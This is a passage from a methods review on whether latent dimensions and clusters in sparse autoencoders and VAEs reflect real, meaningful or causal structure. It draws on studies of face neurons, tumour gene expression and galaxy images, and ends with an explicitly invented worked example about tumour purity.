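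Spare capacity can also reduce agreement. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data with 80 true features. The runs matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 but matched each other with only 0.77, because the surplus features differed between runs. They conclude from such experiments that agreement between runs is a practical lower bound on how well the runs match the true features. This bound does not hold for the linear VAE, which is outside their setting. Its runs agree perfectly, but its latent dimensions have a correlation of only 0.85 with the factors.

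Training many copies of a large SAE takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which features would reappear in others. Given one stable and one unstable feature, they could identify the stable one 87% of the time using six simple statistics. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to its nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

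Nearly all these figures may overstate how well independent projects would agree, because Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every run on the data in the same order and varied only the initial weights.

Comparing features across seeds did reveal one error that interpreting them missed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 network with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few of the features were stable across seeds, yet automatically written explanations of them could still score highly.

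## Latent variables read as scientific findings

Scientists who interpret a latent dimension or cluster can make three claims about it. The first is that it exists, in the sense that retraining would find it again. The second is that it represents a particular property, such as a person's age or a galaxy's shape. The third and most ambitious is that it matches a cause in the world, such as a process in the brain or a tumour. Published studies often have good evidence for one of these claims and little for the others.

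### Neurons that respond to faces

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, asked whether single neurons encode the same properties of faces as single latent dimensions. They used existing recordings of 159 neurons in a face-selective area of the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The recordings came from two macaques as they looked at 2,100 photographs of faces.

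The researchers trained 400 β-VAEs on faces, using 40 values of β from 0.5 to 20 and ten seeds for each. They kept the 51 runs that ranked highest on UDR, the measure of agreement between retrained models. For each neuron, they predicted the firing rate from the latent dimensions with a regression that favours few non-zero weights. The neuron's alignment score, which resembles DCI completeness, is high if one dimension has most of the weight.

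The β-VAEs had higher alignment scores than an ordinary VAE, a plain autoencoder, principal and independent component analysis, two face classifiers and a hand-built model of faces. When Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with random mixtures of them, the β-VAEs' scores fell sharply. The match therefore depends on individual neurons, not just the information in the whole population. Across the 400 runs, UDR and alignment correlated at 0.96, and the relationship also held among runs with the same β.

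Higgins and colleagues selected the β-VAEs by UDR, the ordinary VAEs by their ELBO and the autoencoders by reconstruction error, so the comparison between models is uneven. Because UDR predicts alignment with the neurons so well, part of the β-VAE's lead may come from this difference in selection. The match with the neurons is not circular, though, because UDR does not use the neural data.

The evidence for what the dimensions mean is more mixed. Higgins and colleagues showed 300 people traversals of 11 dimensions and asked them to choose among 17 options, such as "age", "smiling" and "none of the above". On average, 32% chose the most popular label, compared with 12% expected by chance. This share ranged from 11% to 70% and exceeded 30% for only six dimensions. Some of the disagreement was between related labels, such as gender and hair length.

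The dimensions also capture only part of what the neurons encode. For about 10% of neurons, a single latent dimension explained more than half as much variance as all 50 dimensions of the hand-built model. Higgins and colleagues attribute the missing dimensions to the small set of training images. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* (2024), which studied face processing in humans, found that its model did not seem to represent fine details such as the relative position and size of the eyes. Earlier work had found that face areas in primates encode such details.

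A stronger test used 62 faces that the models had not seen in training. Higgins and colleagues predicted each latent dimension from a single matched neuron, then decoded the predictions into images. Twelve neurons were enough for a β-VAE, while an ordinary VAE needed 27 to produce reconstructions that people judged about equally good.

Higgins and colleagues conclude that the visual system may plausibly be optimising a disentangling objective. But a brain and a VAE could learn the same axes through different rules if both follow the main directions in which faces vary. A direct test would be to change the faces an animal sees while growing up and check whether its neurons change as the model predicts.

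### Gene expression in tumours

In *Benchmarking variational AutoEncoders on cancer transcriptomics data*, Eltager, Abdelaal and colleagues (2023) trained six types of VAE on the activity of 5,000 genes in 11,014 samples from 33 types of cancer. They varied the latent size, learning rate, optimiser, initial weights and activation function across 6,480 configurations, and trained each one ten times. They did not vary the regularisation weights, so each loss variant was tested at only one strength.

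A good validation loss did not guarantee a useful code. Two configurations of the ordinary VAE had a validation loss of about 1. Eltager and colleagues grouped the codes into clusters and compared the clusters with the cancer types using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. One configuration scored 0.01 and the other 0.72.

They describe both models as fitting well, but the scale of the data suggests otherwise. They scaled every gene to a variance of 1, so a model that ignores its code and always predicts each gene's average has a mean squared error of 1. If the loss averages the error over genes, the model that scored 0.01 may have collapsed. Eltager and colleagues mention posterior collapse as a possible explanation.

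All six types reached similar top scores. β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE did best on average, but they also accounted for most of the configurations in which training failed. The failures may help explain the high averages. β-TCVAE always failed at high learning rates, where the other models trained but did poorly. If the averages leave out failed configurations, β-TCVAE's average is missing some low scores that pull down the others.

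Eltager and colleagues then compared the latent dimensions with ten characteristics of the patients and tumours, including age, gender, immune infiltration and six mutation signatures (patterns of mutations that particular processes leave in DNA). They counted a characteristic as disentangled if it correlated with only one or two dimensions, using a threshold of 0.1. No model disentangled more than two of the ten:

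| Latent dimensions | VAE | β-VAE | β-TCVAE | DIP-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The criterion is strict because a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variance, and larger codes have more dimensions that can exceed 0.1 by chance. But every model also had a normalised mutual information gap below 0.1, so the poor result does not depend on the threshold alone.

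Some of the overlap comes from the data, because two of the mutation signatures, SBS2 and SBS13, are produced by the same family of enzymes and occur in the same samples. A dimension that tracked the activity of these enzymes would correlate with both signatures, and would arguably be closer to a cause than either. The recorded characteristics are not necessarily the factors that produced the data.

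Clustering worked best with 50 to 100 latent dimensions, while the few disentangled characteristics appeared mostly in models with 10 or 20. Tuning a model to separate cancer types may therefore make its individual dimensions harder to interpret. The settings had fairly similar effects on clustering in a second dataset, which covered healthy tissues (correlation 0.7), although Eltager and colleagues trained each configuration only once on that dataset.

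Single-cell studies face the same problem. *Parameter tuning is a key part of dimensionality reduction* (Hu and Greene, 2019) evaluated Tybalt, a simple VAE for gene expression, on single-cell data. It found that two-layer networks consistently did better than networks of other depths, so Eltager and colleagues adopted two layers. *Tuning parameters of dimensionality reduction methods for single-cell RNA-seq analysis* (Raimundo, Vallot and Vert, 2020) reported 1.5 million experiments on the settings of five methods and noted that earlier comparisons had often used default settings. A method can lose such a comparison because its defaults suit the data poorly.

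Some structure appears under several different methods. *Integrated multi-omics analysis of ovarian cancer using variational autoencoders* (2021) separated cancerous from normal samples using DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA. Principal component analysis, a visualisation method called t-SNE, a VAE and a VAE with an MMD penalty each grouped over 95% of the samples correctly, so the split does not depend on one loss. The smaller clusters among the normal samples lack this agreement across methods, and the study suggests only that they could reflect variation within that group.

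### Galaxies

Tohill, Bamford and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Study of High-Redshift Galaxies*, looked for types of distant galaxy in 6,869 images from the James Webb Space Telescope. They tuned a β-VAE and a VAE with an MMD penalty in place of the KL term, and found that the two reconstructed the images about equally well. They chose the MMD version partly because they wanted a latent space easy to separate into clusters. The β-VAE might have produced different clusters, even though its reconstruction error was similar.

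Tohill and colleagues set the latent size to 23, because beyond that point extra dimensions improved the reconstruction of the background but not of the galaxy itself. They then clustered the latent codes into 11 groups, which they describe as distinct classes. The clustering method repeatedly merges the most similar groups, so it would produce a tree of clusters even from a continuous cloud of codes. The number of groups therefore depends on where they cut the tree. They stopped splitting when a split reflected only image noise or left fewer than 50 galaxies.

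The individual dimensions have less support than the clusters. The strongest correlations with measured properties were 0.49 for asymmetry, 0.43 for the ratio of a galaxy's axes and 0.38 for the Sérsic index, which describes how its light is distributed. With thousands of galaxies, these correlations are very unlikely to be chance, but the strongest accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in ranks. The loss, like that of a Wasserstein autoencoder, has no KL term and gives little reason to expect the latent axes to line up with physical properties. Rotating the codes would change all these correlations but not the clusters, which depend only on distances.

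Two of the clusters that Tohill and colleagues found come from how the images were prepared. The team had rotated every image so that the galaxy's long axis lay in the same direction, because earlier models had used almost half of their latent space for orientation and background objects. Each galaxy could still lie in either of two positions, 180 degrees apart. Tadpole-shaped galaxies with the bright head on one side formed a cluster of 455, and those with the head on the other side formed a cluster of 439. The two clusters had nearly the same structural measurements. Retraining might well reproduce this split every time, so a pattern's stability doesn't show that it reflects a real difference between galaxies.

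Tohill and colleagues also tested the effect of noise by adding it to 15 clear images from each cluster and encoding them again. At the typical noise level of the sample, 87% to 91% stayed in their original cluster. This shows that one trained model's cluster assignments are fairly stable under noise, but it doesn't show whether training with another seed would produce the same clusters.

Portillo and colleagues, who studied galaxy spectra with InfoVAE, were more cautious about individual axes. They called the axes of the latent space arbitrary and applied principal component analysis to the mean codes to obtain new ones. This method determines the new axes only if the codes spread further in some directions than in others, but the prior pushes them towards an equal spread.

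In the ten-dimensional model, the spectra hardly constrained four of the dimensions, and a six-dimensional model reconstructed the spectra almost as well. This is reasonable evidence that about six dimensions are useful for these spectra. However, a random search chose a different λ and different layer sizes for each latent size (λ was 3.0 for six dimensions and 7.7 for ten), so the models differed in more than their number of dimensions.

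The code separated known types of galaxy without labels, and its sequences from old, inactive galaxies to star-forming ones resembled those found earlier with principal component analysis. The labels come largely from emission lines in the same spectra, so the separation shows that the code kept known information, not that it found a new property. Portillo and colleagues also examined the ten most isolated spectra. Four were probably stars the survey had misclassified as galaxies, and the other six had problems such as noise, bad calibration or missing data.

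Alphonse and Scaife (2026), in *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy*, trained a β-VAE with eight latent dimensions on images of radio galaxies. They chose β = 2.3 by looking at the reconstructions and by finding where the curves of the KL term and the average log posterior variance cross when plotted against β. The KL term is never negative and the average log variance is normally below zero, so the crossing point depends on how the plot scales the two curves and is not a natural optimum.

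They named several dimensions from traversals, including the separation between the lobes (the clouds of radio emission on either side of a galaxy) and their difference in brightness. They found the remaining dimensions harder to interpret. The names still have to be checked by comparing the encoder's values with measurements of the lobes.

Alphonse and Scaife also report that the two classical types of radio galaxy form a continuum, which agrees with earlier astronomy. The VAE adds little to that evidence because a large enough β can merge separate groups.

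The researchers used the β-VAE to create altered images for training another network. With the full set of standard image changes, a simple classifier's accuracy was 0.846 with or without the β-VAE's images. When random rotations were left out of the standard set, accuracy was 0.896 ± 0.010 with the β-VAE's images and 0.876 ± 0.027 without them. Such gains may make the β-VAE useful, but they would not show that its dimensions are named correctly.

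### Finding shortcuts in a dataset

A latent dimension can also be useful as a hint about what to check. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, looked for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in a dataset but are irrelevant to the task. They choose the settings as follows:

1. Train a β-VAE with β = 1 and 32 latent dimensions.
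2. Compare the variance of the codes in each dimension with that of the prior, and reduce the number of dimensions until none has a low variance.
3. Raise β as far as possible while every remaining dimension stays informative.

This procedure gave 32 dimensions and a β between 1.25 and 10 for five datasets, and ten dimensions with β = 3 for photographs of lemons. In the linear model with fixed noise, the third step would stop at a β just below the weakest remaining component's variance divided by σ². The rule therefore measures how much regularisation the code can withstand, but does not test whether each dimension follows one factor. Since the search started at 32 dimensions, the result of 32 may reflect the search's upper limit rather than a property of the five datasets.

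Müller and colleagues then rank the dimensions by how far apart the classes lie along them and by their weights in a linear classifier. A person inspects traversals of the top three dimensions and the real images with the most extreme codes. The real images are useful because they show what the encoder responds to.

In the lemon images, the dimension with the greatest distance between classes encoded zoom. Most bad lemons appeared in close-ups and most good ones in pictures taken from further away. The statistics could show only that this dimension predicts quality. A person had to recognise it as zoom and know that zoom has nothing to do with a lemon's quality. In the chest X-rays, the positive and negative images came from different collections. One dimension mixed the patient's position with the appearance of the lungs, but a person could still identify the position as a shortcut.

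Such a finding does not depend much on the seed. Müller and colleagues note that the index of the relevant dimension can change between runs, but once someone suspects that zoom predicts the label, they can check by measuring the lemons in the photographs, without the VAE. The search can miss a shortcut, though, so finding nothing in one run is weak evidence that a dataset has no shortcuts.

### What each claim requires

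These cases suggest different minimum standards for the three claims:

| Claim | What to report | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The dimension or cluster exists | all configurations and seeds tried; how the researchers chose the runs; the share of runs in which it reappears; β, the decoder's noise and the latent size | it appears in few runs, or only with one loss or a narrow range of weights |
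| It has a meaning | how strongly the encoder's values relate to a separate measurement, in data not used to choose the name; the same figures for rival properties and other dimensions | another property fits better, or several dimensions fit equally well |
| It matches a cause | what happens when someone changes the supposed cause and holds other things fixed, or a prediction that rival explanations do not share | the dimension does not respond, or responds equally to something else |

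A report of clusters should include sampled codes as well as mean codes, explain how the researchers chose the number of clusters, and state whether the loss rewards separation. In *SENSE*, Gadirov, Manuel and Frey (2025) add a loss term that rewards compact, well-separated clusters, then evaluate maps of the codes with a score for the same property. This is a sensible way to make the maps clearer, but a high score is then not evidence that the data contain separate groups.

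Searching for a name for a latent dimension also produces false matches. If someone compares ten dimensions with ten unrelated properties in 50 samples, the largest of the 100 correlations is typically about 0.38. Choosing the name using half of the samples and testing it on the other half avoids this problem.

Some studies name the latent dimensions before training. *A variational autoencoder trained with priors from canonical pathways increases the interpretability* (2024) ties latent variables to known biological pathways and reports how closely the variables follow those pathways at different values of β. Studies that name a dimension after training could report the same kind of measurement for it.

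### A worked example

Suppose researchers train a β-VAE with ten latent dimensions on gene expression in 2,000 tumours. In one run, raising the fourth dimension increases the expression of immune genes in the decoded output, so they name the dimension "immune infiltration". Pathologists separately count immune cells in slices of the same tumours.

The researchers train 20 seeds at each of four weights, with σ² fixed at 1, and 20 more with β-TCVAE. They count a run as a match if one of its dimensions has a correlation of at least 0.9 with the original one, ignoring the sign. These invented results would be typical of a promising finding:

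| Configuration | Runs with a match | Median correlation with immune cell count |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, β = 1 | 11 of 20 | 0.55 |
| β-VAE, β = 2 | 18 of 20 | 0.61 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 19 of 20 | 0.62 |
| β-VAE, β = 8 | 2 of 20 | 0.60 |
| β-TCVAE, β = 4 | 17 of 20 | 0.61 |

The dimension exists in a useful sense, since it appears in nearly all runs at β = 2 and β = 4, and with a second loss, β-TCVAE. The researchers should check whether it collapses or merges with another dimension at β = 8. A collapse would be only weak evidence against the finding, but a merger would cast doubt on the dimension's direction. β-TCVAE also has a diagonal posterior, so both losses could lead to the same wrong axis.

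The name seems to have good support too, until the researchers consider a rival. Tumour purity is the share of cancer cells in a sample, and a less pure sample contains more cells of other kinds, including immune cells. At β = 4, suppose that the dimension has a correlation of −0.80 with purity, and that purity and the immune cell count have a correlation of −0.70. The correlation between the dimension and the cell count at a fixed purity is then

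(0.62 − 0.80 × 0.70)/√((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.14

At a fixed immune cell count, the latent variable's correlation with purity is still −0.65. "Low purity" is therefore a better name for it than "immune infiltration", although the traversal, the 19 matching runs and the first external measurement all seemed to support the original name.

The researchers can test the cause by mixing genetic material from cancer cells with material from immune cells in known proportions, and preparing a second series with connective tissue instead. They then encode both series with all the matching runs. If the dimension rises only when they add immune material, the original name was right. If it rises about equally in both series, it responds to the dilution of the cancer cells. Differences between patients along this dimension could then come partly from where the surgeon cut the sample.
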